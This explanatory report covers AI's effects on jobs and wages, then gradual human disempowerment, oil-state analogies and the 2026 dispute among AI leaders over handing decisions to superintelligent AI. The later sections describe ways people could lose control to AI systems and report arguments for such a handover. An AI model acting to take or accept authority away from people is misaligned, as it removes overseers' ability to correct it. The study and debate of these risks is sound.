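Firms hired fewer young workers in exposed occupations, but young workers already in those occupations did not leave or lose their jobs at a higher rate than before. "Displaced" is therefore not quite the right word for most of the people affected, because they never had the job. In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, Kaymak (2026) found a similar pattern in unemployment. Since late 2022, unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations, especially among the young, because people take longer to find work, not because they lose jobs at a higher rate.

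One finding points towards AI as a cause of falling employment among young people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's Economic Index to sort occupations by how people use Claude for them. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where users mainly handed tasks over to Claude, and did not fall in the same way where they mainly collaborated with it. The link between handing tasks over and falling employment weakened steadily with age.

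### Interest rates, overhiring and remote work

A correlation that begins in November 2022 could have many causes. The Federal Reserve had started raising interest rates that March, technology firms were cutting back after overhiring during the pandemic, and the spread of remote work may have made employers less willing to hire beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by measuring how much the gap between the most and least exposed groups shrank when they controlled for each.

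| Allowing for | Gap at ages 22–25, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Interest rates seem to explain almost none of the gap, but the test behind this finding is limited. Its measure of sensitivity to rates comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how higher borrowing costs affected software firms. The gap's continued growth long after rates had peaked is a better reason to doubt that interest rates explain it.

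Overhiring in technology does not explain much either. Leaving out computer occupations made almost no difference, and leaving out technology firms made the gap only slightly smaller. Exposed occupations in general did boom during the pandemic, when young people's employment in them rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations. It has since fallen about 30 points on the same measure, turning the lead into a deficit. The end of the boom can account for the first 13 points of that fall, but that reversal was over by late 2022.

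Researchers disagree more about whether remote work explains the apparent link between AI and junior hiring. Lambert and Schindler found that it accounts for much of the link, using online professional profiles and job advertisements. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could to payroll records and still found a link with AI, so the result seems to depend on the data used.

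Education is the most serious difficulty, because controlling for it halves the gap. With all three controls, the remaining 8 points could be due to chance. Controlling for education may shrink the gap because something other than AI, such as the disruption of schooling in the pandemic, hurt occupations that employ graduates. Or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, in which case the control removes part of AI's effect. These explanations are hard to separate with this data, because graduates make up no more than 35% of any occupation in the least exposed group.

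The earliest declines probably had causes other than AI, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs and which updates the figures monthly. Under the broadest controls, the declines become statistically significant only in 2024. The lab's view is plausible, because few employers could have reorganised their hiring around a chatbot within months of its release.

The gap may also be larger among ADP's clients than nationwide. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but only 2.2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the smaller figure could be due to chance. The two sources nearly agree in professional, information and financial services, at 23.1 and 21.3 points. They differ in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing faster in the exposed occupations. Revisions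 to the survey's population weights explain part of the difference. The ADP sample also over-represents large firms and leaves out new ones, so some of the missing young workers may have found similar jobs at companies it doesn't cover.

### Danish records and American surveys

A more direct test is possible in Denmark because researchers there know which employers use AI. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, journalists and office clerks. They linked their answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024, then compared workers who had adopted chatbots with similar workers who had not.

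They found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, and the estimates are precise enough to rule out an average effect above 2%. This holds even for workers who used chatbots every day and said they saved a lot of time.

Their result for young workers is the harder one to reconcile with the American study. Employment of young people in exposed occupations has fallen in Denmark too, but it fell no faster at workplaces that encourage the use of chatbots than at those that don't. If AI were replacing beginners, we would expect a faster fall at the firms that use it.

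The comparison can miss AI's effect on hiring at firms that haven't adopted it, though. A translation agency that doesn't use AI may stop hiring because its customers now use a chatbot, or because a rival with AI has undercut it. An employer might also delay hiring because it expects better software. The Danish data also stop at the end of 2024, before agents that can carry out long tasks were widely used. In contrast to the Danish findings, an American study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI compared with those that did not, while senior employment hardly changed, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026).

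The Budget Lab at Yale tracks the whole American workforce with the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the official unemployment rate. It has found little relationship between exposure to AI and changes in total employment, and a follow-up that allowed for other differences between occupations found none. Its analysis of 14 October 2026 again showed no clear link, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). The ADP study also found no overall displacement. The Current Population Survey reaches too few 22-year-old programmers to measure a change in their employment reliably.

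In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the same survey to study recent graduates as a group, which avoids most of that problem. They chose June to August 2026 because graduates' unemployment is highest in summer and because 2026 might be the first year with enough AI at work to matter. Their unemployment rate did not jump compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but had stopped looking raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this increase was not significantly larger in 2026 than before.

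Fairlie and Wu's unemployment figures are good evidence against a crisis of graduate unemployment. They are weaker evidence against a narrower problem, that fewer graduates are finding work in occupations exposed to AI. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a café counts as employed in their figures but would be missing from an exposed occupation in the ADP records, so both studies can be right.

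### Has AI held down wages instead?

Employers could also take the gains from AI by giving smaller pay rises. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, argue that this has already happened. Their paper, published in July by the investment firm Apollo Global Management, where both work, compares pay in 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. It uses records of what people ask Claude to do instead of ratings of what AI might do.

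They report "a 6.7% decline in real wage growth" after 2023 in highly exposed occupations, and no detectable effect on employment. They seem to mean that pay ended up nearly 7% lower than it would otherwise have been. The phrase could also mean that growth itself fell by 6.7%, for example from 2% to about 1.9%, but that wouldn't fit their estimate of the total loss, which is $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. The reported losses are greatest for low earners, at 24.3% for service workers, while top earners show no significant effect.

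Only 11 of the 321 occupations in the sample were classed as highly exposed, according to ifeng's *AI Hasn't Taken Your Job Yet, but It Is Already Hitting Your Wallet* (2026), a Chinese account of a CNBC report. Any result for service workers must therefore rest on a handful of occupations at most, and one unusual year in any of them could produce it. Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labour movement, told CNBC that the sample was too small to be convincing. He added that cheaper software could raise pay in other occupations, which would make the exposed ones look worse by comparison. Daron Acemoglu saw no convincing evidence yet of a significant effect on wages in any industry or group, though he thought the evidence on entry-level jobs was growing.

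The paper also conflicts with the payroll study, which found a change in employment but hardly any in base pay. Base pay excludes bonuses and shares, so the payroll study could have missed some losses, but bonuses and shares matter most to high earners, for whom Edlich and Slok find no loss. Among people who stayed with the same employer, base pay grew a little more slowly in exposed jobs. For now, the evidence for fewer openings is stronger than that for lower wages.

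National figures don't show how many workers AI has displaced. Workers' share of output in American non-farm business fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, but it was falling long before chatbots existed. Real wages fell by 0.4% in the year to June, though the end of the unusual shortage of workers after the pandemic has also slowed wage growth.

### Layoffs, call centres and computer science students

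HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* put American unemployment at 4.0% in November 2026. A rate that low rules out mass unemployment from AI or anything else. But AI could still have harmed a small group of workers, and the rate doesn't count people who have stopped looking for work.

Goldman Sachs has counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month. Guy Berger (2026) noted in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)* that new claims for unemployment benefit had dipped below 200,000 a week, which he considered very low. The layoffs attributed to AI over three and a half years roughly equal the new claims filed in one such week.

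The count depends on what companies choose to announce. A firm that hired too many people may attribute its layoffs to AI because that sounds better to investors than admitting a mistake, while another may use AI to cut staff and not mention it. The count also misses jobs that employers decided not to fill, which seem to account for most of the change so far.

A worldwide decline in employment is easiest to see in call centres. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The fall ended more than ten years of growth and began in rich countries as chatbots spread. AI is a likely cause, since chatbots are best at answering routine questions, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. Contact centres and related firms in the Philippines still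 added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to the industry's trade association. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the workers who moved on found other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay.

Students have reacted faster than employers. Undergraduate enrolment in American computer and information science programmes fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, according to Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (October 2026). The fall reflects what 18-year-olds expect to happen to programmers, not what has already happened, and they may be as wrong as the people who took Hinton's advice about radiology. It could also distort later employment data, because if fewer people train as programmers, the number of young programmers will fall even if employers want as many as before.

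### Forecasts and outcomes

The best-known forecast of the last wave of AI was *The Future of Employment* (2013), in which the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. They and a group of machine-learning researchers judged 70 occupations by hand, and a statistical model extended those judgements to 702. Frey and Osborne were estimating which jobs computers could technically do, perhaps within a decade or two. They did not predict how many of those jobs employers would automate, though people often quote the result as a prediction that 47% of jobs would disappear.

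| Forecast | Period | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne: 47% of US employment at high risk | To about 2023–2033 | Unemployment of 4.0% |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic: AI could remove half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% | 2026–2030 | Unemployment of 4.0%, with fewer young workers in exposed jobs |
| Acemoglu: AI adds less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth | Ten years from 2025 | No visible break in productivity growth |
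| Larry Fink, BlackRock: 2026 graduates could face their highest unemployment in years | Summer 2026 | No jump |

Fink's forecast is the only one whose period has fully ended, and it was wrong. Amodei made his in May 2025, so it has years left. Fortune's Chinese edition reported in *AI Hasn't Taken Jobs, but It Has Stolen Wages* (2026) that he had since stepped back from predicting mass unemployment. Acemoglu's forecast looks right so far, but the early years are a poor test because productivity usually lags behind a new technology.

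Forecasters in 2013 were wrong about which tasks would be hard for AI, as well as about how quickly employers would act. Frey and Osborne expected creative and social work to be automated last, so they gave application software developers about a 4% chance of automation and accountants 94%. In the ADP records, young software developers are now among the groups whose employment has fallen most.

### Why AI can do more than it has displaced

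Tests on whole pieces of paid work give a better idea than exam questions of what an employer could hand over to AI. In OpenAI's GDPval, a model and an expert do the same tasks, such as drafting a legal brief or a care plan, and professionals compare the results without knowing which is which. In 2025 the best model matched or beat the expert nearly half the time. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released that October, used complete freelance projects such as animations and building designs. On only 2.5% of these projects did the best agent at the time produce work that a client would accept.

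Those scores are from 2025, and agents have improved enormously since, but the difference between the scores is still informative. A GDPval task comes with clear instructions and the necessary files, while a freelance project can fail because one file is corrupt or one drawing contradicts another. Most jobs are more like a series of freelance projects, and are harder still because nobody has written down the instructions.

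Even when AI can do the work, employers need time to reorganise around it. In Denmark, 85% of chatbot users spent the time they saved on other tasks in the same job. About 17% of users at workplaces that promoted chatbots had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking AI output, compared with 8% elsewhere. Humlum and Vestergaard conclude that work changes well before pay or hours do. They compare this with the early computer age, when the economist Robert Solow said that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

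Employers can also shrink without dismissing anyone. Suppose a company has 1,000 staff, of whom 150 leave each year, and AI lets it manage with 50 fewer people. It hires 100 replacements instead of 150. Goldman Sachs would count no layoffs, but a third of the openings would be gone. Beginners depend most on openings, so they would be hurt first. This is the pattern in the payroll data, though any slowdown in hiring would produce some of it.

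Because of these delays, small effects in 2026 are weak evidence that effects will still be small in 2030. The adjustment could equally be gradual, with new work appearing as old work disappears, or rapid, if companies learn to use agents that need little supervision.

Many economists think governments should prepare before the outcome is clear. On 13 July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab published "We Must Act Now", an open letter signed by more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates. Executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also signed. The four-sentence letter, covered in ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026), warns that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, "but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame". It says large-scale job displacement and major gains in living standards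 are both possible, and asks leaders to build institutions that steer AI towards complementing people.

Such a short letter can attract so many signatures partly because signing it doesn't commit anyone to a particular tax, benefit or law. A month later, the same lab's payroll study found no economy-wide displacement, which is consistent with the letter because the letter is about the next ten years. A government that waited for job losses to appear in the national totals would have to design its response while people were already out of work.

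## Would people whose work is not needed keep power and purpose?

People whose work nobody needed could keep their votes, rights and property as long as governments and companies respected these. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that they do so largely because they need people. If AI did the work instead, people could lose their influence without any hostile machine seizing power.

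### How people could lose power without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues begin by claiming that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, but not automatically. A customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas earn money by supplying it, and she can pay for it because somebody needs her work. People influence these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company, and unintentionally because the systems can't run without them. The researchers think this unintended influence may matter more but is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

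| System | What it needs from people | How that need protects them | What AI could supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Work and spending | Firms must pay workers and please customers | Labour, and decisions about what to buy and build |
| State | Taxes, soldiers and officials | Rulers need cooperation, and soldiers can refuse orders | Revenue, surveillance, weapons and administration |
| Culture | Creators and audiences | Ideas that ruin a community tend to die out with it | Songs, news and companionship, and eventually an audience |

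If AI supplied these things, people would lose much of this protection. Workers can't strike against a company that doesn't employ them, and soldiers can't refuse an order that a drone carries out. AI could also increase the harm from existing bad incentives. For example, a company that profits from keeping people on their phones could use AI to find out what each person can't resist.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a loss of influence in one system spreads to the others. Companies that grow rich through automation can spend the money on lobbying and advertising. A government could solve the economic problem by taxing these companies and paying everyone an income. But the political problem would become more dangerous, because people would rely on the government for money and it would no longer need their taxes.

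The argument concludes that people will be unable to control resources or influence what happens to them. In the milder version, they live comfortably, but most of the economy serves purposes they didn't choose. In the severe version, they can't afford land, energy or food because machines can use the same resources more profitably, and they may not survive. This could happen without anyone wanting it, because a firm that checks every AI decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps people in charge of its defence may fear a rival that has automated its own.

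History gives some support to the early steps. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, while the army was conscripting men too young to vote. But most such examples show governments granting rights when they needed people more, which doesn't prove that they would withdraw those rights if they needed people less. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios of this kind also assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. Mass poverty might instead cause riots, bank failures or new laws that stopped the advance. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance to make unrest easier to prevent, but that would help only a government that already had the surveillance in place when unrest began.

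### What oil states show

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine describe a similar danger, which they call the "intelligence curse". They worry mainly about the governments and companies that would own the AI, whereas Kulveit and colleagues also worry that power could pass to systems nobody controls. Both compare the future to a **rentier state**, which lives on income from a resource such as oil instead of taxing its people's work.

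Suppose a government spends £100,000 educating a child, who later pays £250,000 more in tax than she would have paid without schooling. Even a government that cared only about revenue would educate her. If machines did all the work and she never earned a wage, it would lose the £100,000. A government would then educate her only if it cared about her or feared the consequences of refusing.

Research on oil states supports part of the comparison. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reviewed hundreds of studies and found robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer, increases some kinds of corruption, and helps start violent conflicts in poor and middle-income countries. But making a dictatorship last longer is different from turning a democracy into one. Other political scientists, using newer data and methods, conclude that there is no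 law-like link between oil and authoritarian rule. Ross (2018), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, adds that researchers disagree considerably about the mechanisms. That disagreement matters for AI because the analogy relies on one mechanism, that a government which doesn't need its people's taxes stops listening to them.

Oil states also differ widely in how they treat their people. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which both earned slightly more than $8,000 a year per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Each country had a single autocratic ruler for decades. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. An oil-rich ruler still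 needs human soldiers and police to put down a revolt, but a ruler with automated forces might have much less reason to fear one.

Norway is the best-known exception. Its government saves oil income in a public fund worth more than $300,000 per resident, and it remains one of the world's most democratic countries. But it had been a stable democracy with little corruption for decades before it found oil. Masi and Ricciuti reported in 2019 that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. If the analogy with AI holds, this is encouraging for today's democracies but discouraging for people living under dictatorships.

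AI differs from oil in ways that weaken the comparison. An oil field can provide an income for decades with little new invention, while an AI company that stops improving its models soon loses customers to rivals. Competition might keep AI cheap and prevent a few owners from collecting most of the gains, but it wouldn't give the owners a reason to employ people. Oil states at least have a reason to educate workers for other industries, because oil runs out.

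### Can votes, property or loyal AI protect people?

Votes and legal rights don't formally depend on usefulness. A court will protect the inheritance of a child who has never worked. But somebody has to enforce these rights. A president who loses an election leaves office partly because soldiers and officials would stop obeying anyone who tried to stay. If AI systems did those jobs and obeyed whoever held the password, a losing president could more easily stay in power. A country could reduce this danger by building military and administrative AI that refuses illegal orders, provided that no single person could change what it refuses.

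Pensioners keep political power without working, but workers expect to retire and so have a selfish reason to protect pensions. In a fully automated economy, the owners of the machines would have no such reason to protect a basic income, because they wouldn't expect to need it.

Owning shares could give people an income that doesn't depend on the government's goodwill. This assumes that ordinary households own enough shares before wages fall, and that the shares keep their value as the economy changes. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by Beren Millidge about the English landed aristocracy, who owned much of the country's wealth at the start of the Industrial Revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But the aristocrats stayed rich for a long time, so their example is better evidence that owners can lose power than that they become poor.

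AI systems might also represent people by reading proposed laws, negotiating and objecting on their behalf. Kulveit and colleagues include such delegates among their own remedies. A delegate would have to be loyal to its user rather than to the company that runs it, and about as capable as its opponents. A household with one loyal agent may still fail to stop a data centre whose developer has ten thousand agents.

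All these protections are easier to create while people are still needed. Public opinion still matters to AI companies. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) cites a survey in which 57% of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community. A country acting alone might fear falling behind, so Kulveit and colleagues think limits on AI's role would need international agreement. They also say nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

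### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued over whether people should ever give decision-making power to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 25 November, reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would hand over authority to such systems, and in many cases should. They argue that once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than anyone, refusing to let it decide would cause deaths.

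Mills connected this view with past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February, Amodei said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. A spokesperson told Axios that Amodei has often argued for human control and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

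Two rivals had recently taken the other side without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future". In September he had told the United Nations Security Council that powerful AI should remain under human control and international oversight.

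Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should stay subject to legitimate democratic processes, even if giving it power would be more efficient. He distinguished letting AI govern from letting it complete a task. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reported that he had mixed views on AI driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish, because in some of these cases greater autonomy could save many lives. He accepted that companies might need to slow or stop some uses to limit job losses, or to prevent AI from building its successors too autonomously. He also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Axios stood by its report.

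Altman and Amodei both seem to oppose handing control of society to AI. According to Castro, Altman called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea". Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, quotes Amodei using the same words about handing governance to AI. Commentators disagree about whether to believe Amodei. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds Amodei's stated opposition consistent with his earlier public statements. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks Amodei's writing, and more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders, suggest otherwise.

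Others openly defend a handover. The blogger Scott Alexander, quoted in *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), would let a godlike AI arrange the world as it saw fit if people were satisfied that it shared their values. Teslo asks how anyone could be sure of that, and how most of humanity would have consented. Better testing might answer the first question, but it couldn't show that people had agreed to be ruled.

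Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told an audience at Harvard that there is a "silent consensus" in the AI industry that AI will take increasing control of companies and governments, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). He said people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good, and he urged the audience to reject it.

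On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more specific proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that AI laboratories would agree on the limits and put safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Rival companies and countries would have to accept the same limits, and there would have to be some way to check that they kept to them. Mowshowitz thinks every alternative to a handover is at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI at all.

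### Delegating a task or giving up authority

Amodei usefully distinguishes delegating a task from giving up authority. A town council that lets an AI time the traffic lights has delegated a task, because the council chose the goal, can see whether the queues get shorter, and can switch the system off. If the council let the AI decide whether to spend the town's money on roads or schools, and couldn't overrule the decision, it would have given up authority.

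A council can also lose authority without choosing to give it up. Suppose it keeps the right to overrule the AI's budget, but no councillor can follow the AI's reasoning, and every change they have made to its figures has made things worse. After a few years, the council's vote would be a formality. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science well enough to know what is happening. Some of the radiologists in the blood-clot study already accepted nearly everything their AI flagged, though, unlike the councillors, they had the training to disagree.

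To reverse a decision to hand work to AI, people need the skill to do the work as well as the legal right to take it back. A hospital that stopped training radiologists for twenty years could quickly change its rules, but it couldn't find anyone to read the scans. The same applies to AI research, where Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's work in August under human supervision. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, wants companies to report to governments how much of this work they have automated. These reports wouldn't prevent a handover, but they would make it harder for one to happen unnoticed.

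### Would people still have reasons to do things?

People could keep their votes and a good income and still have little to do that mattered to them. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes two ways this could happen. In **shallow redundancy**, nobody needs a job, but people still have practical reasons to make an effort in the rest of their lives. In **deep redundancy**, those reasons disappear too.

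A retired teacher might grow vegetables to eat well, swim to stay healthy and study Italian to talk to her son-in-law. She no longer has a job, but she still has reasons to make an effort. If a robot grew better vegetables, a pill kept her just as fit and an earpiece translated perfectly, she could still garden, swim and study, but she would no longer need to do so to get those results.

Bostrom thinks people whose work is not needed could still live good lives. They could enjoy swimming for its own sake, or set themselves goals that require effort by definition. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but then she wouldn't be playing golf. Chess players accept a similar restriction when they play without a program. Other people can also give someone reasons to do things that a machine can't do for her. If a woman's son-in-law is touched that she learned his language, she couldn't have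 achieved the same thing by using a translation earpiece.

In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), John Danaher argues that people should welcome the end of paid work. He thinks work is bad for many people and getting worse, because it takes up much of their lives, puts them under an employer's control and is often insecure. He worries more about automation outside work, which could leave people passive as machines solve problems they might have enjoyed solving themselves. He would prefer a future in which people develop their skills and characters in games and other activities whose results don't matter much to anyone else.

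Games may not replace everything that work provides. Teslo complains that optimistic accounts of the future hardly explain how people would remain useful to one another. A nurse may dislike her shifts and her manager but value being needed by her patients. Danaher's argument is persuasive about the shifts and the manager, but games can't make her needed in that way. Friends and family may still need her company, though not everyone has them.

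### What unemployment and retirement can show

Unemployed people are often unhappy. In a 2009 meta-analysis, Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser found psychological problems in 34% of unemployed people and 16% of employed people. Studies that followed the same people over time showed that losing a job was at least part of the cause. In the early 1930s, researchers visited Marienthal, an Austrian village whose factory had closed, and found that people were borrowing roughly half as many library books as before, even though they had far more free time.

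But the people of Marienthal were also poor, and unemployed people usually lose income, time with colleagues and the structure of their days all at once. They may also feel ashamed because their neighbours are still working, and they are expected to look for a job they can't find. If nobody needed a job, the shame and the search would probably disappear, and so would the poverty if people received a good income.

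Two studies suggest that much of the misery of unemployment comes from being without a job in a society that expects people to have one. In 2014, Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that long-term unemployed Germans became markedly more satisfied with their lives when they officially retired. Their days hardly changed, but they were no longer expected to work. In 2003, Andrew Clark found in British data that unemployment hurt people less when more of those around them were also out of work.

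Getting money without working for it doesn't seem to make people miserable. Swedes who won large lottery prizes were still more satisfied with their lives over a decade later, according to a 2020 study by Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini. In an American trial that Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in 2024, a thousand people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years. They worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group that received $50 a month, and spent much of the extra time on leisure. Most winners and recipients who had jobs kept them, so these studies show very little about life without work.

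Retired people are closer to a life in which nobody needs their work, but they can look back on a career and feel that they have earned their rest. A 20-year-old who never expected anyone to need her work would have no career to look back on. She also wouldn't have spent years preparing for a job, and might find it odd to build her life around one. If machines replace only jobs, researchers can learn something about her life by studying retired and unemployed people. Studying these groups would teach them much less about deep redundancy, because retired and unemployed people still have to cook, look after grandchildren and keep themselves well.
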